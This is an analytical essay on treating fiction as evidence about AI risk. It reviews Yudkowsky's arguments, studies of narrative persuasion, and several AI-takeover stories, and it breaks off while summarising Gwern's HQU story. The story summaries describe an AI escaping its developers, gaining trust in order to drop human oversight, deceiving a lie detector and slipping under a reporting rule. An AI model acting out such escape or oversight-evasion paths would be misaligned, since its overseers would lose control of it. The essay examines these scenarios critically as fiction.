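# Fiction by AI risk advocates and the fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence

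## Why fiction is not evidence, and what it does to belief

Journalists and audiences cite *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when discussing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and people who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone have written their own stories to explain why. Someone relies on fictional evidence when they treat an invented event as if it were an observation and draw conclusions about the real world from it. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades. He introduced it in a 2003 talk and gave the full argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

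Yudkowsky also writes fiction, some of it about AI. Two of the works at issue are his, the parable *That Alien Message* and the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The others are *Universal Paperclips*, a game that grew from a thought experiment about AI; a short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen about an AI takeover; *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones; and *AI 2027*, an account, with dates, of how the next few years might go. A reader who returned to the 2007 essay ten years later, when Yudkowsky was well known for fan fiction, called the irony "delicious". Another reader replied that there wasn't much irony, since such fiction gives people examples of more rational behaviour than they have met in other novels. Whether that reply is good enough depends on what Yudkowsky ruled out.

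### What Yudkowsky argued in 2007

He starts with a conversation he kept having. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the other person answered with the Terminator, the Matrix or Isaac Asimov's robots. This was a mistake even though nobody claimed that the films were true.

Fiction is poor evidence partly because storytellers choose plots that entertain. Yudkowsky borrows an observation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor, though this may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots. Yudkowsky thinks a careful viewer can't fully correct for this by discounting heroic endings, because a story has the wrong form for analysis. A forecaster who doesn't know which of three things will happen can assign a probability to each, but a novelist has to pick one. He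 illustrates the difference with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%, and there is a fair chance that the hero is somebody else.

A reader objected that stories fail as analysis for the simpler reason that their authors aren't trying to be realistic. Yudkowsky replied with an example about the stock market. An analyst has to be able to assign a 60% chance to a rise and 40% to a fall. A storyteller can roll a die to choose between them, but must then write that the market rose or that it fell, which leaves out the probability of the other outcome.

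A story's title becomes shorthand for the details its author had to invent. *The Matrix* stands for a war that machines win, a decision to keep the losers alive, capsules to keep them in and a simulated world to keep them quiet. Each of these is a separate assumption, and a person who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* takes on all of them at once.

Yudkowsky calls the capsules of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition" and complains that people take it up without the 98 bits of evidence they would need to find it. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, so 33 bits are enough to pick one person from everyone alive. A 100-bit proposition is one candidate among 2^100, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30, assuming for simplicity that all start out equally likely. After 98 halvings, four candidates are left, at which point it makes sense to ask about this one in particular.

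Real evidence usually makes one candidate likelier than its rivals rather than ruling the others out completely, but the arithmetic is much the same. The right capsule starts at odds of 1 to 2^100. If each bit of evidence doubles those odds, they reach 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) after 98 bits, and the probability passes 99% after only nine more. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make a possibility worth considering. Someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that evidence and started with the last few bits.

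The figures are invented. One reader complained that every probability in the essay was fictional, and that Yudkowsky had not estimated how often people commit the fallacy or how much it harms them. That is a fair criticism of the essay's psychological claims, but the arithmetic still holds because it only requires that the range of possible futures be very large.

A film also shapes which questions people ask. People with *The Matrix* in mind picture robot armies winning after a long struggle, so they ask who will win. They don't picture a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task) winning at once by means nobody foresaw. Nor do they ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the starting conditions. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether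 the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, because anyone who answers either question has already accepted that there are only two options.

People can remember fiction as if it were history. Viewers of the Terminator films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war, so they hadn't taken the films for prophecy. Yet some people, on hearing "suppose we build a very smart AI", reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. To Yudkowsky, they sound like someone citing the fall of a small Italian city-state in the fourteenth century and wondering whether it will happen again. Similarly, viewers who have watched three of the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold too, though nobody has ever observed a real Borg.

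Yudkowsky thinks the worst damage is that other people's images stop viewers from using their own imagination. Viewers remember the film first and never think about the question for themselves.

In probability theory, an observation E supports a hypothesis H when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false. The ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) measures the strength of that support, and its base-2 logarithm expresses it in bits. Hollywood would have made *The Terminator* whether or not real AI leads to nuclear war, so the ratio is about 1 and the film provides about zero bits of evidence.

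Fiction can carry a little evidential weight when it hints at what a thoughtful author believes. Yudkowsky found this exception when he nearly broke his own rule. Someone had argued that the science fiction author Vernor Vinge must not expect much from brain-computer interfaces, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a man who doesn't exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had decided to write the character that way, perhaps because it matched Vinge's best forecast and perhaps for some other reason. A later reader added that if the question is what Vinge thinks, the lost hardware is relevant, because it explains why the character is weak.

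That seems right, even for stories by people who have spent years thinking about AI. Their plots do carry information about their opinions, but these authors have mostly stated their opinions outright elsewhere, and where they have, the story adds little as testimony.

### Evidence and insight

In January 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, argued that fiction can provide insight even though it can't provide much evidence. Dai described a main form of insight as a hypothesis that a person had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would already have considered every hypothesis, so it wouldn't need insight. People haven't considered every hypothesis, and they may first encounter one in a novel.

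This conflicts a little with the arithmetic about bits, because finding the candidate is the work that Yudkowsky accused film viewers of skipping. Both can be right, though. A novelist can suggest a candidate, and somebody then has to look for the 98 bits elsewhere. The people who argue from *The Matrix* never look. One of Dai's readers objected even to taking candidates from novelists, who ask what setting would entertain, and thought that in a sane world candidates would come from serious analysis of what could happen. The reader contrasted the Terminator with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that destroys everything else in its unlimited pursuit of making paperclips, and which nobody would have invented while looking for a good villain.

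*Learning from counterfactuals*, a 2020 LessWrong post, argues that a reader's own reaction is a real observation even when the plot is invented. Someone appalled by a story about extinction has learned something about what they care about, which they should keep separate from how probable they think the story is. A commenter on the post warned that readers can also absorb a writer's false beliefs about cause and effect. Suppose a novelist wrongly believes that policy X leads to outcome Y, and writes a novel in which the hero does X, Y follows and everyone is happy. A reader may conclude that Y is good, which is harmless, but many will conclude that X is good, without noticing that they have accepted the novelist's claim that X leads to Y. This is the main risk with stories about AI, because the dispute is mostly about whether training an AI in a certain way leads to a certain kind of behaviour,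 and whether that behaviour leads to disaster.

Readers of the 2007 essay made a more modest case for fiction as shorthand. Asking "you saw *The Matrix*?" is much quicker than explaining from scratch the idea that people might be living in a simulated world. One reader called this lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, and guessed at a saving of more than a hundredfold. The same reader admitted underestimating the noise it adds. A listener reminded of the film also thinks of its capsules and leather coats, which aren't part of the idea.

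Another commenter was writing a paper on self-replicating machines that might roam the galaxy destroying civilisations, and had to decide whether to mention Fred Saberhagen's novels about such machines. The commenter's rule of thumb was to cite fiction only when it bears directly on the point, there is a valid reason to credit it (Saberhagen did have the idea), and the bias it introduces doesn't harm clear thinking too much. The bias can run in either direction. A vivid story can raise people's estimate of the danger it depicts, but when this commenter gave a talk on the machines, some listeners took the whole subject less seriously, apparently because it now sounded like science fiction.

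### Experiments on imagination and belief

Yudkowsky's claims about memory and judgment are empirical, and psychologists had tested several of them before he wrote.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, ran experiments with 877 people and found that they judge how frequent or probable something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This works fairly well, because common things are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something else makes an example memorable. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe one of the tests, in which participants got a list of names with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 participants, 80 judged the sex with the famous names to be more numerous. Kitzmann and Mistele also report a later refinement by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues. People who had to recall six occasions on which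 they had been assertive rated themselves more assertive than people who had to recall twelve, because the difficulty of recalling twelve mattered more than the number of examples. If that carries over to fiction, one film that everybody remembers may affect a person's estimate more than a dozen cases that are hard to recall.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely that Carter would win. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major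 end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses. In both experiments, Carroll asked some participants to explain the imagined event as well, which made no difference. The findings fit Yudkowsky's account quite closely, since everyone in the study knew that they were making something up, but the mixed football result suggests that the effect is less dependable than he makes it sound.

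Adding detail to an imagined future can make people think it more probable, which is awkward for anyone who writes detailed futures. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. It is always an error because every world in which A and B both happen is a world in which A happens, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In July 1982 they gave questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for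 both events, so adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Among 245 Canadian students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Yudkowsky describes the Istanbul experiment again in another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, and invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Each added detail makes the prediction less probable, even though it can make it feel more plausible.

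Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had drawn the wrong lesson from the experiment. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question. The version that mentioned Poland reminded people of a believable way for relations to collapse, and they might reasonably have raised their estimate because of it. On this reading, the other group's estimate was too low because they hadn't imagined how a collapse could happen. The experiment shows that the two answers are inconsistent, since if invasion and suspension together have a 0.47% chance, suspension by any route must have at least that chance, but it doesn't show which group was wrong. This ambiguity matters for fiction about AI. A story that depicts a disaster in detail will probably raise readers' estimate of it, which could be a distortion or could correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had pictured how the disaster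 might happen. Telling which requires evidence from outside the story.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a broader attack, which Collins reviews point by point in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argued that biases such as the conjunction fallacy can disappear when the question concerns frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own data support this well. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is narrower, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share making the error dropped to 25%. So people can reason properly about combinations if the question helps them to count. A story doesn't help them do this, because it presents only one case.

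Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used an actual story, which neither Carroll nor the Istanbul study did. By transportation they mean absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and mental imagery all focused on its events, and they measured it with a 15-item questionnaire. In three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, participants read an account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some were told that it came from a newspaper, others that it was a short story, and in the third experiment some were told that it was a doctor's dream. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, for instance that such killings are common, though the differences were modest. They were also less critical of the story. When readers in the second experiment were asked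 to go back and circle anything that seemed false, the more absorbed ones circled about 4 passages on average and the others between 10 and 11.

The label made almost no difference. Readers who thought they were reading fiction were about as absorbed and persuaded as readers who thought they were reading news. But the three experiments are weaker evidence than that suggests, because they are correlational, and something else about the absorbed readers could explain their beliefs. Many participants (about a third in the first experiment) also couldn't say afterwards which label they had seen, and a label that people forget can't have much effect. The account was also true, since Green and Brock had adapted it from a doctor's book about how people die.

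Their fourth experiment, with 258 students, addressed most of this. The text was a short story about a starving boy and his dog, adrift on the ice, who resist the urge to eat each other. Before reading, participants had to mark whether the text was fiction or a historical account, and nearly all of them still knew which it was at the end. Control groups read an unrelated story or none. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the controls averaged 4.50 and the readers 4.75. The shift was real but small, about 0.4 standard deviations. Students who had to look for difficult words while reading were less absorbed, and their beliefs shifted less. Labeling the story as fact or fiction again made no detectable difference.

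This is the most useful of these results for Yudkowsky's argument, because the story influenced readers even though they knew it was fiction. But the effect was only a quarter of a point on beliefs about loyalty, measured right after reading, which is much smaller than the "havoc" he suspected a two-hour film of wreaking on people's judgment.

Later research has kept the general picture but complicated it. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review more than two decades of work, including a 2014 meta-analysis by Tom van Laer and colleagues, and treat absorption as a well-established way that stories change attitudes. They now think that absorbed readers' attention comes and goes, and that readers check the story against their own lives rather than leaving the real world behind. When their own experience contradicts the story, they are likely to turn critical and stop being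 absorbed. Readers can make this check when a story is about shopping malls or friendship. It would seem to protect them much less from a story about superintelligence, which no reader has experienced, but this is an inference from studies on other subjects.

### Three uses of a story

In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a scenario can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge how probable something is. A similar distinction applies to fiction about AI. A story can illustrate an argument, show that something could happen, or forecast what will happen, and a story that is useful for one of these purposes can be worthless for another.

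A fictional illustration clarifies an argument whose support lies outside the story. It is legitimate if the argument still holds when the plot is removed and the premises are stated plainly. An illustration usually cheats when it relies on the ending to persuade readers. A critic of one of Yudkowsky's later parables gave the example of a story meant to demonstrate the power of prayer, in which a man prays and then wins the lottery. People do pray and do win lotteries, but the story is still fictional evidence because its author chose the outcome.

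A possibility story is meant to show that an outcome could come about through steps that are each credible. This is a weak claim, so the author needs only some reason from outside the story to think that each step could happen, but a single impossible step breaks the chain. Even if every step is possible, the story is almost no evidence of how probable the outcome is. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, all happen only about 11% of the time. Refuting one path doesn't refute the outcome, though, because an outcome can be likely even when every particular path to it is unlikely. For example, a chess master will probably beat a novice, but nobody could name the sequence of moves in advance.

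Unlike a storyteller, a forecaster has to assign probabilities, compare the chosen future with the ones left out, and make claims definite enough to be proved wrong by a known date. Yudkowsky's parody of the hero with three possible weapons shows why none of that fits inside a narrative, so a forecaster who writes a story has to supply it separately. Even the most likely path is usually improbable once it contains enough detail, so a reader who wants to know what to expect also needs the author's probabilities for the other paths.

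## Parables and games that illustrate an argument

Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008) about seven months after he warned his readers against arguing from fiction. He states the parable's moral and includes some mathematics, so a reader can set the plot aside and see how much of the argument remains.

### *That Alien Message*

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, each by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as ones and zeros. After 16,384 of them the sequence starts to repeat with small differences, like successive rows of a picture, and after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits it stops. Researchers spend years on the picture, and one of their two best theories is that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second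 picture arrives ten years later and fits that theory. The third forces physicists to revise their equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Thousands of years later, humanity realizes that tentacled creatures are trying to teach it the word "rock". The creatures run the human universe as a simulation, and they aren't very intelligent. The humans pretend to be stupid too, work out the creatures' psychology and talk their way onto the creatures' internet. They then pay one of the creatures to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines that let the humans act directly in the creatures' world. All this takes three of the creatures' days and half a billion human years, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast.

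The humans stand for an AI and the creatures for its programmers. The simulated universe is the computer the AI runs on, the flickering stars are its input from something like a webcam, and the vials are its first means of acting on the physical world. The reversal is clever because it puts readers who can't see how an AI would escape from a computer, or why it would want to, on the side planning the escape. One early reader didn't notice the reversal until the end.

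Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of what he saw. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be under consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". One frame might be enough if the camera also showed a bent blade of grass.

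Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data, as people had told him, but replies that the limit is very high. If each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, 4,194,304 bits with no redundancy could in principle single out one possibility among 2^4,194,304. To reach the limit, a reasoner would need something like Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could calculate. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, then updates the weights after each observation. No real computer could run it, and the humans in the story fall far short of it.

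That argument doesn't depend on the stars or the tentacles. But it only sets an upper limit on what four million bits could convey. A particular four million bits may convey less, and the author wrote the story so that the pictures could be deciphered.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the falling apple in 2023. A superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames, including that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. After that the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 looks much like what the first 20 predicted. Extra data can also be worthless, like a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on.

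The gravity between visible objects is far too weak for a webcam to detect. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. (titotal forgot to divide by the apple's mass and so gives an acceleration ten times too small, but even the correct figure moves each apple only about a nanometre in ten seconds.) To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that something off screen is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything it can see. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from the fact that gravity and acceleration feel the same, but the evidence for general relativity came from tiny anomalies in Mercury's orbit and in starlight passing the sun.

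At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its two pictures, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The software that made them contains no theory of gravity, so nobody could have correctly deduced one from them.

Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had claimed only that the AI would think of general relativity, not that it would believe it. titotal had acknowledged that reading and reasonably set it aside. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory some weight before the first frame arrives, so if "under consideration" means only that, the apple is irrelevant. Another reader estimated that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. Someone else pointed out that the AI would also have to infer the camera, the planet and the apple, which take far more bits to describe than the laws do. One of the more persistent defenders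 of general relativity's simplicity declined to defend the claim about three frames, because nothing important depended on it. That seems the best reply, because the apple example is an overstatement and a dangerous AI could learn physics from a textbook instead.

A bigger problem is that the humans in the plot are in a different position from an AI. *That Alien Message - The Animation* (Writer, 2024) announced a film version, whose script Arthur Frost adapted and Yudkowsky reviewed. In the comments, titotal called it a fun story but a really bad analogy for AI risk, because the humans have a whole universe to compute with and can run real physical experiments. An AI in a data centre has only the hardware its owners give it, and humanity as a whole will have more computing power until the AI has already taken over part of the world. The AI would therefore have no equivalent of the humans'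 thousands of years of quiet research. The creatures also seem never to have met a simulated civilisation before, whereas any dangerous AI will come after many weaker ones, some of which may have caused trouble. In titotal's version, the creatures' first message warns that the last people they contacted broke into their internet, and that the creatures are now watching.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the analogy was poor but thought the story was a fairly reasonable way to build intuition for why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be so dangerous. Another commenter, mako yass, argued that no analogy is strong enough to reason from, and that people should use stories to improve their general models of the world. The story helps readers imagine what a huge advantage in speed and intelligence would mean, but it gives them no reason to expect such an advantage,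 because Yudkowsky invented the factor of 60 billion.

Developers have now lived with a long series of weaker models, as titotal expected, which counts against the parable. In the parable's favor, they also train their models on much of the written internet and let many of them browse it, so a real AI can skip the millennia of deciphering. A reader made nearly the same point in 2008.

### *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*

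In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he writes fiction. He had just published *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet one alien species that eats its children and another, the Superhappies, that wants to abolish suffering. An anonymous reader noticed that they agreed with him more after reading it, and took this as a sign of manipulation. The economist Robin Hanson similarly worried that a good writer can shift people's moral beliefs through the choice and order of dilemmas, so he preferred philosophers who argue openly. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the explicit arguments first and had made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could. Hanson replied that explicit arguments elsewhere are no reason for readers to lower their guard.

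Yudkowsky's main defence of fiction is that it communicates experience. In one of his stories, a teacher fires questions at a student, who keeps shouting "Less than a second, sensei!" until that answer is wrong and he has to stop and think. A reader who has fallen into the same rhythm learns something about completing patterns that a plain warning wouldn't teach. Yudkowsky also argues that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction, because it is easier to claim that slavery is good for the slave than to write a believable story in which it is.

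Yudkowsky admits that stories mislead too. During a debate about whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people, somebody posted a short story about the torture victim. A fair reply would have needed a story for every speck. Yudkowsky tried to send a message that repeated "DUST SPECK" for about a thousand lines, but the mailing software stopped it.

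A commenter on the essay pointed out that Yudkowsky had done something similar in *Three Worlds Collide*, where the plot partly takes the place of argument. The story gives the Superhappies good arguments, but of its two endings, the one in which they prevail is a short, dull account of how horrible everyone finds the future. The other is twice as long and full of clever ideas.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015, teaches by example on a much larger scale. Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, so Harry already knows about experiments and cognitive biases when he reaches wizarding school, and he starts testing magic. On the train there, he tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a rule, and that she can test other triples before guessing what it is. She tests only triples that fit the rule she has in mind,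 and each one passes. Her guess is still wrong, because the actual rule is any three increasing numbers. When the psychologist Peter Wason gave people this puzzle in 1960, most of them also got it wrong at first.

The irony that one reader of the 2007 essay found delicious mostly disappears in scenes like this one. In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, Currie (1996) points out that most fiction is false and readers generally know it, so they can't learn from it just by believing it. A reader who picks up the habit of looking for tests that could prove a guess wrong isn't treating Hermione as evidence, and can try the puzzle on a friend. *Cracks in the glass*, an essay on moral learning from fiction, opens with a would-be champion skier who can't learn much by watching champions, because they go too fast and a beginner doesn't know what to look for. An expert who points out the crucial parts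 of the technique helps much more. The novel teaches reasoning in a similar way, by slowing it down and naming the mistakes.

The story can't show that the technique works, though. A video of a champion shows someone who really got down the mountain, but Harry succeeds because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. Harry and Draco Malfoy conclude from a few family histories that a single gene controls magic. Real research rarely pays off so fast, and a reader who takes Harry's success rate as typical will overestimate how much a clever person can deduce from a little data. The falling apple exaggerates this in the same way. Near the end, Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to find Harry a way out of a death trap, with a shorter and sadder ending if they failed. Other people then had to do some of the reasoning, though he still set the rules and judged the answers.

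The novel succeeded in attracting an audience. LessWrong's surveys in the early 2010s listed it among the ways people had discovered the site, where many of them first encountered the arguments about AI. The surveys can't show whether the novel also made readers better judges of those arguments, because they covered only the people who stayed.

Yudkowsky was happy to use fiction for "shorter philosophical points" but was more hesitant about stories set in the future. The 2009 essay ends with his worry that long fiction of this kind can get past readers' critical faculties, and that warning readers about fictional evidence doesn't stop them from generalising as if they had seen the events happen.

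### *Universal Paperclips*

Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer, a short thought experiment, in a 2003 paper. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It threatens people because they might switch it off and because the matter around them could be made into paperclips, not because it hates them. The example illustrates what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky has long used a different version, in which nobody asked for paperclips and training has left the AI with the goal of making some tiny, pointless molecular shape.

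One commenter on AI fiction compared the paperclip story to a Zen koan because it sounds insane until the listener grasps orthogonality, and then it makes perfect sense. The commenter thought more realistic stories were too easy to mistake for the usual evil-robot film. The absurdity is an advantage in an illustration because hardly anyone comes away expecting actual paperclips. The story's details therefore mislead people less than the Terminator's do.

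Frank Lantz, then the director of New York University's Game Center, turned the idea into a browser game in 2017. The player acts as the AI and starts by clicking a button that makes one paperclip. The player then sells paperclips to buy wire and machines that do the clicking. As production grows, the humans in charge grant the AI "trust", which it uses to add processors and memory that unlock new projects. Some projects, such as curing cancer and achieving world peace, earn more trust. When the AI has enough trust, it releases hypnotic drones and no longer needs human permission.

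In the second stage, swarms of drones turn the planet into wire and factories turn the wire into clips. In the third, the player sends self-copying probes into space. Some copies drift from the original goal, and the player has to fight them. At the end, the only matter left is the AI's own equipment, which the player can take apart to make the last few clips, for a total of 3 × 10⁵⁵.

The game's rewards make the player behave like the maximizer. The number of clips sits at the top of the screen and always goes up, and every purchase makes it go up faster. Players soon want money, computing power and trust as means to make more clips. They work out for themselves the standard argument for why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might still seek power. The game presents the step that ends humanity as another upgrade, and many players click on it without pausing.

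Lantz, a game designer and not a campaigner, began the project as a way to learn JavaScript. He has said in interviews that an addictive game gives people first-hand experience of being driven by an arbitrary goal. Players who notice how little they cared about the humans have learned something about single-mindedness, but not that a real AI would be single-minded, because the game's rules fix the goal, offer nothing else to want and guarantee that the humans hand over control. Unlike a maximizer, players also eventually get bored and stop playing.

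### *On Fleshling Safety*

In October 2025, Yudkowsky published *On Fleshling Safety*, a 23,000-word dialogue that he described as nonfiction in a fictional frame. It came out a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also contains parables. The dialogue's heroes are two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, modelled on the robot constructors in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Humans again play the part of the AI, and the machines play the developers. Trapaucius long ago seeded a planet with simple life. When he visited it 20,000 years ago, he found creatures made of flesh chipping stones into axes, and Klurl is alarmed to hear this.

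Trapaucius has proofs that the fleshlings are harmless, such as that they can't multiply 64-bit numbers and that their muscles are too weak to turn a centrifuge that refines uranium. Klurl answers that clever creatures would find ways round such obstacles. They also argue about "korrigibility", a machine child's built-in willingness to let its maker correct its goals. Trapaucius has seen young fleshlings obey their parents, so he expects the whole species to obey him and hand over its precious metals. Klurl replies that many other motives, perhaps some mixture of "love", "imitation" and "respect", would produce the same behaviour in childhood but might not extend to a stranger in a spaceship.

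Klurl's argument relies on simple arithmetic. If evolution favours korrigibility by 10 to 1 over each of 1,000 rival motives, the probability of korrigibility is 10 / (10 + 1,000), or about 1%. If there were only ten rivals and evolution favoured korrigibility by a trillion to one over the strongest, korrigibility would be nearly certain. Trapaucius therefore has to show that the pressure favouring obedience is strong enough to outweigh all the alternatives together, not just that it exists.

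When they arrive, they find thousands of nuclear missiles and a species motivated by love and respect. A woman they abduct for questioning fools their lie detector.

One critic called this a misuse of the form because Klurl is right by coincidence. Nothing he knew pointed to those particular motives or to nuclear weapons within 20,000 years. The critic wrote a parody in which two characters argue about the next output of a random number generator. One fears it will be 8,888,888,888 and spends the story refuting the other's silly reasons for doubting it. The machine then displays 8,888,888,888. The refutations are sound, but they give no reason to expect that number.

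A defender replied that Klurl doesn't predict love or missiles. Klurl offers them as possibilities that Trapaucius has no grounds for ruling out, and he says that "I don't know" can be the better answer. Yudkowsky chose examples that are true of humans so that readers would know they were possible. The critic answered that although humans are real, their arrival just in time to prove Klurl right is made up, like the lottery win in the story about prayer.

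The defender accepted the lottery example and drew a test from it. The story about prayer is unfair because people who pray hardly ever win the lottery. In another story, someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class, tries again and succeeds. Some people take the class and still can't build a table, but the outcome is representative enough for the story to be fair. A rare outcome can be fair too, if its rarity doesn't help the lesson. For example, a poker player in a story might need a royal flush, wish on a star and get a full house. A full house turns up only about once in 700 deals, but almost any other hand would have shown equally well that wishing doesn't work.

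So a story is fair if real situations like the one it sets up reasonably often have outcomes that support its lesson as strongly as the invented one does. By this test, the match between Klurl's examples and the planet is harmless if the lesson is only that Trapaucius was overconfident. It is unfair if readers conclude that people who worry like Klurl tend to be right about the details. The critic thought readers would inevitably conclude this, since the story keeps showing how much more reasonable Klurl is. The defender conceded that some might.

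The test works for lotteries and woodworking because people know roughly how often each outcome occurs. Somebody who believed that most woodworking classes were useless would apply the same test to the table story and call it a cheat. People don't agree on these frequencies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks that minds trained to behave well will usually end up with motives their makers didn't intend, so he considers the fleshlings a representative case. Someone who expects training to work will consider them as unusual as a lottery win. The story was supposed to support a view of AI training, but readers need to already have one to judge whether the story is representative.

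Without its plot, the dialogue rests on arithmetic about rival motives, which is sound but needs numbers that nobody has, and on one real case, the human species. Evolution produced minds that want many things besides what it selected for. One of the main disputes is whether AI training is enough like evolution for this to be a guide, and the dialogue hardly addresses it. One reader noted that people who trusted the Claude models of 2025 argued that the models had learned from human writing what following instructions means, and that training had gotten them to do it closely enough to be useful. That argument may be wrong, but Trapaucius never makes it. He argues instead that obedience is the natural way for any mind to think. He is a buffoon whose demand rises from half of the fleshlings' rare metals to nine-tenths as the debate goes on. In 2009 Yudkowsky had taken pride in giving the Superhappies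 the best case he could write, but he didn't do the same for Trapaucius.

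## Stories that trace a path to catastrophe

A parable like *On Fleshling Safety* can at most persuade readers that an AI's motives might go wrong. Many doubters can't see how a program running in a data centre could kill everyone, whatever its motives. A possibility story describes one way it could happen.

One credible path is enough to rebut the claim that catastrophe could never happen, but the path's probability is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, and usually a very low one. An estimate requires knowing how many other paths exist and what they have in common. If there are 100 independent paths, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if all 100 begin with the same step, such as an AI acquiring a goal its makers would have forbidden, and that step has a 10% chance, the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 10%, however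 many paths follow from it.

To rule out the outcome, a critic therefore has to find a link that none of the paths can do without.

### *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*

Gwern Branwen wrote *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to help readers imagine a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within hours, days or weeks. He used only known kinds of neural network and known effects of making them bigger. He writes in the preface that the story may "stretch your imagination and defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", but gives no probability for the scenario.

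The title combines Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office, with the paperclip maximizer. A tired researcher at a company called MoogleBook reruns an experiment because a reviewer wants error bars. The system, HQU, evolves its own learning methods by earning rewards in simulated games. The run is too small to fall under an international reporting rule that would have required a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. During the night, HQU improves sharply by luck and forms a concept of itself.

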